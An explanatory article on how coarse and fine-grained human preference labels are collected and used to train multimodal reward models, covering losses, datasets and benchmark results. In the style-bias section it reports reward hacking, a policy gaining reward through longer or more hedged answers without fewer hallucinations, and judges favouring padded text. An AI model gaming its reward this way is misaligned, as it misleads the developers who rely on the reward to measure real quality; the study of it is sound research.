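# Fine-grained and coarse preference annotation for multimodal reward models

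## Preference labels, reward models and what granularity means

A multimodal reward model is a neural network that scores another model's output when the input or output includes images. It learns from human judgments, and developers use its scores to train or steer the other model. That other model is either a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, such as a description of a photograph, or an image generator, which makes or edits an image from a text instruction. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses one function for both, r(x, y), which gives a single number for how well people would like output y given input x.

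Developers learn this function from people because nobody can write a formula for a good description or a good picture. People can, however, say which of two is better. That choice is the simplest preference label, and it is coarse. The same annotator could give finer labels by rating the realism of a picture, underlining the false words in a description, or drawing a box around a badly drawn face. A label's granularity is how small a part of an output, or how specific a quality, it refers to. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual shift in the field from single labels toward written critiques and rewards with several dimensions. Whether the extra detail is worth collecting depends a good deal on how it is used in training.

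### A red umbrella and a sixth finger

Take a photograph of a woman at a bus stop in the rain, with a brown dog at her feet and a blue umbrella in her hand. A vision-language model describes it in four sentences:

> A woman waits at a bus stop in the rain. A brown dog sits at her feet. She holds a red umbrella. Behind her, a cyclist rides past a bakery.

Only the colour of the umbrella is wrong. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning text that describes something the image does not show. Hallucinations were very common in 2023 models. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) found that about 30 percent of the text from InstructBLIP, a leading model of the time, was hallucinated. They counted absent objects, wrong descriptions of real objects and wrong relations between objects as hallucinations.

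An image generator given the prompt "a violinist playing on a rooftop at sunset" might produce a picture with the violinist, the rooftop and a sunset with lovely light, but with six fingers on the hand holding the violin's neck. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found that only about 10 percent of the images in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset made up mainly of pictures from Stable Diffusion models, were free of artifacts and implausible content. Their examples of these flaws include hands with more than five fingers.

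The umbrella contradicts the input. The hand contradicts nothing in the prompt, so a check of the picture against the prompt would pass it.

### From a choice to a reward

The method for using preference labels to improve a model came from work on text-only language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then sample pairs of outputs for the same input, ask people to choose between them, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they use the reward model to improve the policy, the model that the reward trains or steers. Developers now usually build a multimodal reward model by copying a vision-language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number.

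To turn choices into a training signal, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing one output over another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

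$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose an annotator compares the red-umbrella description with one that gets the colour right, and picks the correct one. The reward model scores the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 and a loss of −log 0.69 = 0.37. Had the annotator picked the red umbrella, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability, here 0.31, so training hardly changes the gap for a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin. The scores have no meaning on their own because the loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss.

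The formula takes two complete descriptions and a label for which one was preferred, so it does not record that a single word decided the choice.

Some newer reward models, which Wang and colleagues call generative, write their verdict as text instead of computing a number. Such a model reads both outputs, often writes out its reasoning, and ends with a letter for the better one. In the basic version, the training loss is the negative log probability of the letter that matches the human choice. Researchers usually evaluate both types of reward model by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model prefers the output that the human label marks as better. A score gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 5.

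Developers can spend a reward in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs for one input and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that its outputs earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this phase:

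$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far apart the two models' output distributions are, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective for image generators, with the picture in place of the text.

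Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the reference model's probabilities, with each output weighted by exp(r/β). Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

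The term Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the input, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Here ρ(y) is the logarithm of the ratio in the previous formula, which divides the policy's probability for y by the reference model's. It is positive when the policy gives y a higher probability than the reference model does. If β is 0.1 and the policy's log probability is 5 above the reference model's for the winner and 3 below it for the loser, the gap is 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8, which gives the same loss of 0.37 as before. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

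Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through many small denoising steps, so the probability of a finished picture is hard to compute. As described in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Diffusion-DPO therefore uses an upper bound on the loss and replaces the probabilities with noise-prediction errors. The loss is lower when the policy improves on the reference model's denoising more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

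### Naming a fault and locating it

"Fine-grained" has two meanings in this literature, and papers rarely specify which one they use. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished them early, for text-only models. One is the category of error that a label names, such as irrelevance or factual falsehood. The other, which the paper calls density, is how short a stretch of text each reward covers, and so how precisely it locates an error.

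Some papers use "fine-grained" or "granularity" to describe scores for separate attributes. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses "fine-grained" for a set of scores on one image, such as how photorealistic or distorted it is, that don't indicate which part of the image they refer to. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "granularity" to cover scores for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, along with written reasons and an overall ranking.

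Span labels and region labels show which part of a text or image a judgement applies to. Gunjal and colleagues had annotators divide descriptions into segments and mark each one as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (interpretation that goes beyond what is visible) or unsure. In *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026), fine-grained feedback means a separate score for each region of an edited picture. An experiment on photorealism scores is therefore weak evidence about boxes drawn around hands, even if both papers have "fine-grained" in the title.

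Many annotation schemes record both where an error is and what kind it is. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset of 155,000 samples, labels individual tokens (words or pieces of words) and classifies each hallucination as an object, attribute, relationship or scene error. Annotators for Liang and colleagues clicked on the flawed spots in a picture, marked the prompt words that the picture misrepresented, and gave four scores. A short written explanation can also give the type and location of an error, and *ImageDoctor* (2025) pairs written reasoning with heatmaps of the flawed areas.

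In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct responses by rewriting only the faulty segments. Changing "red" to "blue" shows where the error is and what type it is, and also supplies the right answer.

For the two examples, the labels might look like this:

| Kind of label | Description with the red umbrella | Picture with the six-fingered hand |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-output label | Loses to a description with the right colour | Might still beat a duller picture with normal hands |
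| Attribute scores | Faithfulness 3 of 5, helpfulness 5 of 5 | Prompt match 5 of 5, aesthetics 4 of 5, plausibility 2 of 5 |
| Span label | "red" is inaccurate, the rest accurate | Nothing to mark: the picture honours every word of the prompt |
| Correction | "red" becomes "blue" | No text to rewrite |
| Region label | Nothing to mark: the photograph is not at fault | A point, box or mask on the hand, with the judgment "implausible" |
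| Written reason | "The umbrella is blue." | "The hand on the violin has six fingers." |

### What detail might buy

The simplest argument for finer labels is that they yield more information per output. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit. A true-or-false verdict on each of the four sentences carries up to four bits, and four scores on a five-point scale carry up to about nine. Real scores usually carry less because they tend to move together. For example, an annotator who finds a picture implausible will probably also mark down its overall quality.

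Another argument concerns credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward. In the standard setup that Wu and colleagues describe, the last token of the text receives the whole reward and every other token receives zero. If the umbrella description scores badly, the training algorithm has no direct sign that "red" was the error, so it also penalizes the mentions of the rain, the dog and the bakery. Image generators have the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual reinforcement learning methods apply one score to every position in the picture, so the sunset gets the same training signal as the sixth finger.

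Enough data should fix part of this. Over thousands of pairs, brown dogs turn up among the winners about as often as among the losers, and their effects cancel. Yu and colleagues make the point more carefully by splitting the difference between a winner and a loser into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Y_p is what people actually prefer, Y_s is a shallow bias that correlates with winning, such as the use of certain favourite words, and Y_n is random variation in phrasing. More data averages out Y_n but not Y_s, because the bias still correlates with winning however many pairs are collected. When the winner is a corrected copy of the loser, the two differ only in the repaired words, which removes most of both Y_s and Y_n.

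Su and colleagues describe a similar problem with images. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, artifacts and faithfulness at once, so a reward model can reach high pairwise accuracy by learning which images are attractive.

Finer labels can also spare annotators from weighing different kinds of errors against each other. If one description gets an umbrella's color wrong and the other leaves out a dog, choosing the better description means deciding which error is worse. Annotators who label individual errors can mark the word "red" as wrong without making that comparison.

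Fine-grained annotation helps only if the training method uses the detail. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models, which output one number, make poor use of annotators' written reasons. Some methods, including segment-weighted versions of DPO and region-level reinforcement learning, do use the annotated locations to train the policy.

### What it might cost

Detailed annotation takes time. In the *MM-RLHF* project, a single question with long answers took annotators more than eight minutes on average. Wu and colleagues report that their fine-grained and pairwise tasks each took about six minutes per question, but the pairwise task covered four outputs in six pairings, while the fine-grained task covered only one output, including a corrected rewrite. Collins and colleagues state the trade-off in general terms by giving each attribute its own price. If all attributes cost the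 same, scoring eight attributes of one picture costs as much as scoring one attribute on each of eight pictures, and the reward model may well learn more from the eight pictures.

Finer labels are also harder to place consistently. One annotator might mark an error at "red", another at "red umbrella" and a third at the whole sentence. In the study by Wu and colleagues, pairs of annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. The researchers therefore set the reward for factual errors at the sentence level. Attribute scores are noisy too, because people may have no firm view on how "captivating" a picture is. Collins and colleagues warn that a long list of such questions can overload annotators and add errors.

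A fine-grained form can also leave out important questions. Suppose annotators rate only brightness, humour and match to the prompt. The violinist scores well on all three, and the data don't record the sixth finger. An annotator asked only "which is better?" could have taken it into account, because an overall choice can reflect any flaw, including those the form's designer never thought of.

Some faults cannot be tied to a specific part of an output. A description that omits a dog in the image has no false word to underline, so Wu and colleagues let annotators mark missing information only for the answer as a whole. Yang and colleagues, although they focus on regions, still assess naturalness and aesthetic quality for the whole picture.

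## Labels for a complete response or image

A whole-output label is one choice, rank or rating for an entire description or picture. People and models produce these labels in different ways, but nearly all of them are converted before training into pairs of a preferred and a rejected output.

### Choosing between two

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model to learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning. To build the dataset, the team took 10,000 conversations about images and had their own model generate new versions of the last reply, with enough randomness that the versions differed. Crowdworkers then compared two replies and chose the one with fewer hallucinations. If they judged that a tie, they chose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. Collecting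 the data cost $3,000, or 30 cents a comparison.

The annotation form puts honesty ahead of helpfulness, but the stored record contains only the image, the conversation, the two replies and the index of the preferred one. It doesn't show whether a reply was preferred because it avoided a false claim or because it was more useful. The researchers trained a single reward model on both kinds of preference and left a separate honesty model for later.

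Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the image preference labels in *Pick-a-Pic* from people who wanted to generate images for themselves. Their web app shows two images for a prompt that the user wrote. The user picks one or declares a tie, and the app replaces the rejected image with a new one. This repeats until the user changes the prompt. The researchers recruited through social media, required a login, and banned users who judged implausibly fast. When they wrote the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgments on 66,798 prompts. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the second public version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs.

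The tie button was a deliberate choice. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues tried four images without ties, two without ties and two with ties, and the last option gave the best engagement and the best agreement between raters. Their loss handles all three possible answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat{p}_i)$$

Here p is (1, 0) if the user preferred the first image, (0, 1) if they preferred the second and (½, ½) for a tie, while p̂ contains the reward model's probabilities. When the user prefers one image, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a preference for the first image gives the same loss of 0.37 as before, and training widens the gap between the scores. A tie gives a loss of 0.08, but training narrows the gap, because the loss reaches zero only when the scores are equal.

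### Ranking several

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a professional annotation company. To be hired, applicants had to agree with the researchers often enough on a test. Inspectors double-checked every annotation. For each prompt, an annotator saw four to nine images, rated each on seven-point scales for prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, and then dragged the images into five slots from best to worst. Each slot could hold at most two images, which limited the number of ties.

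Ranking is a quick way to produce preference pairs, because an order of k images contains k(k − 1)/2 of them. Nine images give 36 pairs, but fitting them into five slots forces at least four ties, which leaves at most 32 usable pairs. Over two months the annotators produced 136,892 pairs on 8,878 prompts, or about 15 per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, since an annotator who puts one image a slot too high may flip several at once.

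The annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults. Malformed bodies were the most common, with an average frequency of 21 percent across prompt categories. The reward model was not trained on these labels, because its loss uses only the ranking.

The Human Preference Score series shows how fast such datasets grew. The first version seems to have had 25,205 choices, collected from the Discord community of Stable Diffusion users, over about 98,000 images. (*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives these figures under the name of the second version, but they don't fit its size.) The second version has 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs, as *BalancedDPO* (2025) reports, so many pairs have more than one vote. The third reward model in the series, *HPSv3* (2025), picks the human favourite in 76.9 percent of pairs from its own test set, 85.4 percent from the second version's and 72.8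 percent from the PickScore test set. (PickScore is the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic.)

### How often people agree

Those accuracies don't look low compared with how often people agree with each other. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators preferred the same image in 65.3 percent of pairs, and two of the researchers did so in 71.2 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

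Disagreement between annotators limits how often a reward model can match their labels. Suppose every pair has an answer that most people would give, and each annotator gives it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 65.3 percent implies a p of about 0.78. Under these assumptions, a reward model that always chose the majority answer would match a single annotator's label about 78 percent of the time. ImageReward's figure was 65.1 percent on its test prompts.

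Some of the disagreement comes from differences in intent and taste rather than error. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict which image a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen. They scored 68.0 percent, against 70.5 for PickScore and 56.8 for random guessing (which is above 50 because ties earn half a point). The paper calls PickScore's result superhuman, but these people didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Pick-a-Pic also records which anonymous user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to model individual taste, fitting a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most pairs.

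### Pooling and relabelling

Developers soon turned from crowdworkers to other models to label text about images. VLFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2024, contains responses from 12 vision-language models, with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4V. For recent reward models, developers pooled several such datasets and then tried to clean them.

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with two multimodal datasets and one of text-only pairs. They removed duplicates, near-duplicates and pairs without a clear preference, using GPT-4o as a check. They then trained a provisional reward model on the roughly 200,000 remaining pairs and used it to score the responses. Where the preferred response scored low, or barely above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new preferred response. The final dataset had about 190,000 pairs, including a further set of science and mathematics problems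 that human annotators judged. The resulting model scored 73.1 percent on VL-RewardBench, a test of about 1,250 pairs.

When GPT-4o rewrites only the winners, its style may appear mostly in winning responses. A reward model could then do well by recognizing that style without looking at the image. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) criticizes other datasets on similar grounds. In one, a single model wrote the rejected responses, and in another, the winners often came from the stronger models.

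Their own pipeline picks one model at random for each question and has it write all the candidate answers, so that the winner and loser usually share a style. GPT-5.2 receives a reference answer and scores every candidate on six criteria, including accuracy and completeness. It scores the candidates once together and once separately, and the researchers keep a pair only if the same answer scores higher both times. They train the reward model on which answer won and which lost, without the six scores.

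To use human choices between images, the same team shows the reward model both images and treats the sentence "Image 1 is better than Image 2" as the winning or losing response, depending on the human label. In a test with 50,000 pairs, this method gave 63.1 percent accuracy across three benchmarks of judgments about text. An earlier conversion, which treated each image as the input and the prompt as the response, gave 53.0 percent.

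### Quality, quantity and mix

Adding more of the same data improves accuracy only slightly. ImageReward's accuracy rose from 63.1 to 65.1 percent when its training set grew from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts. Switching the underlying network from CLIP to BLIP, both of which match images with text, improved accuracy about as much as the eightfold increase in data. Similarly, DT2IT-MRM scored 77.5 percent overall with 50,000 pairs from its pipeline and 78.9 percent with 317,000.

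Cleaning the data can matter more. Zhang and colleagues added five public datasets, including VLFeedback, to their initial pairs, first as they were and then after curation. To curate the data, they had several reward models vote on each pair and flipped the labels that the vote contradicted most strongly. They kept the pairs whose labels agreed with their latest reward model and sent the rest to a panel of vision-language models for a majority vote. Then they retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

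| Training data for DT2IT-MRM | Pairs | Accuracy over all test pairs | Mean of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Initial data plus public datasets, uncurated | 942,000 | 75.5 | 81.7 |
| Initial data plus public datasets, curated | 929,000 | 80.5 | 84.1 |

Doubling the data without cleaning it lowered accuracy over all test pairs by almost four points but slightly raised the mean of the benchmarks. The mean rose because accuracy on the smallest benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has only 170 samples, jumped from 84.7 to 92.9 percent. One of the added datasets, MM-RLHF, comes from the same project as that benchmark. A reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs alone scored 94.7 percent there but 51.2 percent on VL-RewardBench, barely better than chance, probably because it had learned patterns specific to that dataset. Curation improved both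 overall accuracy and the benchmark mean, so both measures support cleaning the data.

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets. Dataset size predicted very little about how well the models performed. The model trained on SHP, which has 348,000 text-only pairs, scored 35.9 percent on VL-RewardBench, while the one trained on RLAIF-V, which has 83,000 multimodal pairs, scored 73.2 percent. The researchers also compared a text-only dataset of 300,000 pairs with a subset of the 63,000 pairs that had the widest gaps in score. The model trained on the subset came within three points of the one trained on the full dataset on each multimodal benchmark.

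In the BaseReward experiments, text-only preferences carried over to images surprisingly well. Training on Olmo-2, a text-only dataset, gave better results on two of the three multimodal benchmarks than training on MMPR's two million multimodal pairs. The researchers credit the safety and mathematics content of the text data. But on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, models trained on MMPR or RLAIF-V scored above 90 percent, while none trained only on text reached 63. The final BaseReward model was trained on 2.8 million text-only and multimodal pairs. Its exact scores deserve some caution, since *DT2IT-MRM* points out that its results on parts of VL-RewardBench don't add up to the overall figure and that outsiders can't reproduce them because the model isn't public.

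In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues train a generative reward model with reinforcement learning, mostly on text. The model is trained first on 400,000 text-only pairs, then on 20,000 multimodal pairs with captions in place of the pictures, and finally on 20,000 pairs with the pictures themselves. It averaged 75.9 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6 for a generative model trained only on the multimodal data. Without the text stage, the average fell to 68.8, although that experiment also removed a round of fine-tuning that taught the model how to write its reasoning. Removing only the final stage lowered the average to 72.6, so training on the pictures adds something that captions don't provide.

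### Two outputs with different flaws

On the LLaVA-RLHF form, workers should prefer a description that leaves out a dog in the image to one that gets the colour of an umbrella wrong, because an omission doesn't count as a hallucination. A worker who thought the dog mattered more would have to choose the description they considered worse.

Xu and colleagues' rules for such conflicts usually put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt. An image that matches the prompt clearly better can still win if its other faults are slight, but not if it gets a person's body wrong. The six-fingered violinist at sunset should therefore lose to a violinist with normal hands and no sunset. A Pick-a-Pic user, who has no rules to follow, might well choose the sunset. A pooled dataset would record both choices simply as winners, without showing that the two people used different criteria. Yu and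 colleagues raise the same problem about ranked responses in *RLHF-V*.

Written rules make the labels more consistent, but they also build the researchers' priorities into the reward. Someone who disagrees with those priorities can't remove them later, because the preference pair doesn't record which fault decided the choice.

### One score for thirty words

The description with the red umbrella has 30 words, and 29 of them are fine. LLaVA-RLHF's single score per reply therefore runs into the credit assignment problem, and DPO has the same problem in another form. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

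$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When the response loses, the DPO loss pushes down every term in this sum with the same weight, including the terms for the rain and the bakery. If the winning response begins with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. But two independently sampled descriptions usually diverge within a few words, and the terms after that point don't cancel exactly.

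More pairs can average out much of this, but not a bias towards a certain style.

### Style in place of quality

In LLaVA-RLHF, ordinary reinforcement learning with the larger reward model raised the policy's score on LLaVA-Bench, a general test graded by GPT-4, from 86.3 to 93.4. But the score on MMHal-Bench, the team's own hallucination test, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues found that the policy was gaining reward by writing longer answers, even though the crowdworkers had been asked about hallucinations first. They then gave the reward model captions of the image and added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1, but because they made all three changes together, it's hard to say which one raised it.

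In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) counted hedging phrases such as "appears to be" and "suggesting" in VLFeedback. To limit the effect of length, they used only pairs whose responses differed by at most 15 percent in word count. The preferred responses contained 2,664 hedging phrases and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The share of responses with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6 against 55.5 percent, so the preferred responses mainly hedged more often within a single answer.

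This alone doesn't prove a bias, because a model that writes "appears to be" about a blurry object may be more careful, and a good judge should reward that. So the researchers also added hedges, a stock opening phrase and a sentence of filler to 96 responses, without changing the claims about the image. Three newer judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, all scored the padded versions higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. This shows that wording alone can raise a score, but the experiment can't separate the effect of hedging from that of the other padding, and it didn't include GPT-4V as a judge.

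After DPO on the VLFeedback labels, the policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before. Those labels came from a model, so the VLFeedback counts can't show whether human annotators have the same weakness or a different one.

Liang and colleagues then relabelled responses from the same pool, using a model's internal activations to score how much of each response the image supports. Before training, 52.7 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on one benchmark mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. DPO with GPT-4V's labels reduced this to 43.7 percent, and DPO with the new labels reduced it to 18.7 percent. The model trained on the new labels also covered slightly fewer of the objects in another benchmark's images, 48.0 percent compared with 51.8 percent before training. Since both sets of labels apply to whole responses, much of the problem with VLFeedback came from what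 the judge rewarded, and finer labels from the same judge might have had the same problem.

### Pairs that are all easy

A pair also doesn't show how much better the winner was. *DT2IT-MRM* describes preference strength as relatively uniform in the two datasets behind IXC-2.5-Reward and InternVL2.5-MPO, with mostly strong preferences and few close calls. The paper argues that a reward model trained on such data needs many examples and tends to overfit. This is plausible, since easy pairs contribute little to training.

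Their evidence for the remedy is weaker. When a question's candidates were all good or all bad, they had a model write a worse or better one. This raised overall accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 percent, but it also added 50,000 pairs. Dropping the pairs on which GPT-5.2's two rounds of scoring disagreed raised accuracy more, to 78.7 percent, with less data.

The *BaseReward* result with the 63,000 widest-gap pairs seems to suggest the opposite, and Skywork-VL Reward excludes near-ties. A label is probably more reliable when the gap is wide, but narrow-gap pairs teach finer distinctions if they are labeled correctly. When labels are noisy, it may be sensible to exclude the narrow-gap pairs. A dataset that recorded the strength of each preference would let developers choose whether to do so.

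### Why developers still use them

Whole-output labels are cheap to collect. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per label, and Kirstain and colleagues collected nearly a million from volunteers who were generating images. Annotators didn't have to agree on where an error begins or learn a list of categories. The same volunteers probably wouldn't have been willing to do more detailed work, such as drawing boxes around fingers.

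Labels for a complete response or image also reflect considerations that no annotation form covers, such as what a Pick-a-Pic user wanted the picture for. Other people who tried to guess the users' choices did only about 11 percentage points better than chance, which suggests that they couldn't see much of what those choices were based on.

Pairs are also easy to combine. Rankings of nine images, GPT-4V ratings and clicks in a web app can all be converted into pairs of a winner and a loser, and a model can be trained on all of them with the same loss. Developers have pooled millions of pairs. Datasets with different categories or rules for marking errors would be much harder to merge.

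The resulting reward models are useful despite their flaws. Human raters preferred images selected by ImageReward to randomly selected ones 77.1 percent of the time. InternVL2.5-8B's score on a general conversation benchmark rose from 72.1 to 81.8 when DT2IT-MRM chose the best of four answers. Errors on single pairs matter less when developers compare image generators, because many of the errors average out. HPSv3 gets almost a quarter of the pairs in its own test set wrong, yet its ranking of generators has a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking.

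## Scores for separate qualities and written reasons

Annotators can show which fault decided a choice by scoring named qualities separately or writing down their reasons, without marking a particular word or region. The *MM-RLHF* project collected both scores and reasons, but its reward model learns from only some of what the annotators wrote.

### Scores, ranks and reasons

For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues started from more than 10 million questions about images, along with video and safety material. They grouped similar images and sampled from every group to get about 30,000 queries. Three or four strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each query. More than 50 annotators spent two months judging the answers, while eight experts checked their work and sent poor annotations back.

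An annotator rates each answer on five-level scales for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, and briefly notes the reason for each score. The faithfulness scale runs from "severely inaccurate" to "highly accurate". The description with the red umbrella would probably get the middle level, which is for generally accurate descriptions with minor errors. The annotator then ranks all the answers to the query and explains the ranking. The rankings yield more than 120,000 pairs. The paper's estimates of the average time for a long question range from six minutes to more than eight.

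Ties would normally produce no pairs, so the annotators break them by hand. If all the answers are equally bad, the annotator writes a correct one, which becomes the winner. If they are equally good, the annotator plants an error in one of them, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question or a false detail in a long description, and the altered copy becomes the loser. A planted error has the same advantage as a correction, since the winner and loser differ in little else. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

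Human annotators also noticed when a question was flawed. One geometry problem asked for the length of a side without giving enough information to work it out. Two models calculated an answer anyway, and automatic annotation ranked one of those wrong answers first. The human annotator pointed out that the problem had no solution as stated.

### A critique before the score

The *MM-RLHF* reward model has two output layers on top of one vision-language model. The first writes a critique c of an answer y to a query x. The second reads the query, the answer and the critique, and outputs a number. The critique layer learns to predict the annotator's reason token by token:

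$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, y)$$

The scoring layer has the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that each reward now depends on a critique as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big)$$

Training minimizes the sum of the two losses. It uses reference critiques from the dataset for c_w and c_l, because the model's own critiques are unreliable at first and would add noise to the scores. The finished model has to write its own critique and then use it to score the answer, so a mistake in the critique can carry over into the score.

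The annotators' reasons were accurate, but training on them directly brought no significant improvement, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the reasons' brevity and conversational style. They had GPT-4o expand each reason into a critique and told it to keep the strengths and weaknesses that the annotator named, not to answer the question itself, and to avoid speculation. For example, "The umbrella is blue" might become a few sentences explaining that the description gets the umbrella's colour wrong and so misreports a visible detail. The critique loss has a term for every token, so a longer critique gives the model more to learn from, even if it contains no new facts. GPT-4o may also have added some judgments of its own.

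Neither loss uses the scores for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. The researchers describe these scores as underused. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about written reasons but don't show whether attribute scores improve a reward model.

### How much the reasons helped

The researchers compared several versions of the reward model on their own benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The stricter measure counts a query as correct only if the model orders every pair of answers to that query correctly.

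| Version of the reward model | Pairs ordered correctly (%) | Queries with every pair correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, no critiques | 75 | 50 |
| Trained on the short human reasons | 79 | 57 |
| Trained on the expanded reasons | 85 | 67 |
| Given the human reason at test time | 93 | 87 |

The last row is an upper limit because the person who wrote the reason also ranked the answers, so the reason largely reveals the ranking. The result still shows that the scoring layer scores answers in line with a good critique, and that much of the remaining error comes from the model's own critiques.

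The benchmark has only 170 pairs, so the ten-point gain from expanded reasons amounts to about 17 pairs. Pairwise accuracy rose from 70 to 100 percent on questions with long answers and from 70 to 92 on video, but fell from 79 to 71 on short answers and from 69 to 66 on safety. Long answers contain more for a critique to address, which may explain the difference. The score-only model's reported 50 percent on the stricter measure doesn't match the category results, which fit a test of 46 queries with about 26 ordered perfectly, or 57 percent. If 57 percent is right, the short human reasons would have no advantage on that measure.

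A larger comparison, however, favored a model that outputs only a score. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues, a team with the same first author, trained several kinds of reward model on the same set of about 200,000 pairs. The score-only model reached 64.5 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, a test with about 5,000 items, and 75.6 percent on VL-RewardBench. The critique-based model reached 63.9 percent on the first and 62.8 percent on the second. It did much better than the score-only model on safety and bias, with 78.5 percent against 42.9, but worse in most other categories.

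GPT-4o wrote the critiques for that experiment. The researchers say the manual critiques in the original project worked slightly better but were hard to scale up, so the comparison is mainly evidence against critiques written by a model. Even with human critiques, the original reward model wasn't reliable on every benchmark. It averaged only 50.2 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 62.4 percent for GPT-4o. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues also say this type of model depends heavily on the quality of its critiques.

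Reasoning before a verdict can still help a different kind of reward model. The *BaseReward* comparison included R1-Reward, a generative model that reasons at length. After fine-tuning alone, R1-Reward scored 72.5 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, already above the plain model. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 82.2 percent, but its 71.4 percent on VL-RewardBench was still below the plain model's score.

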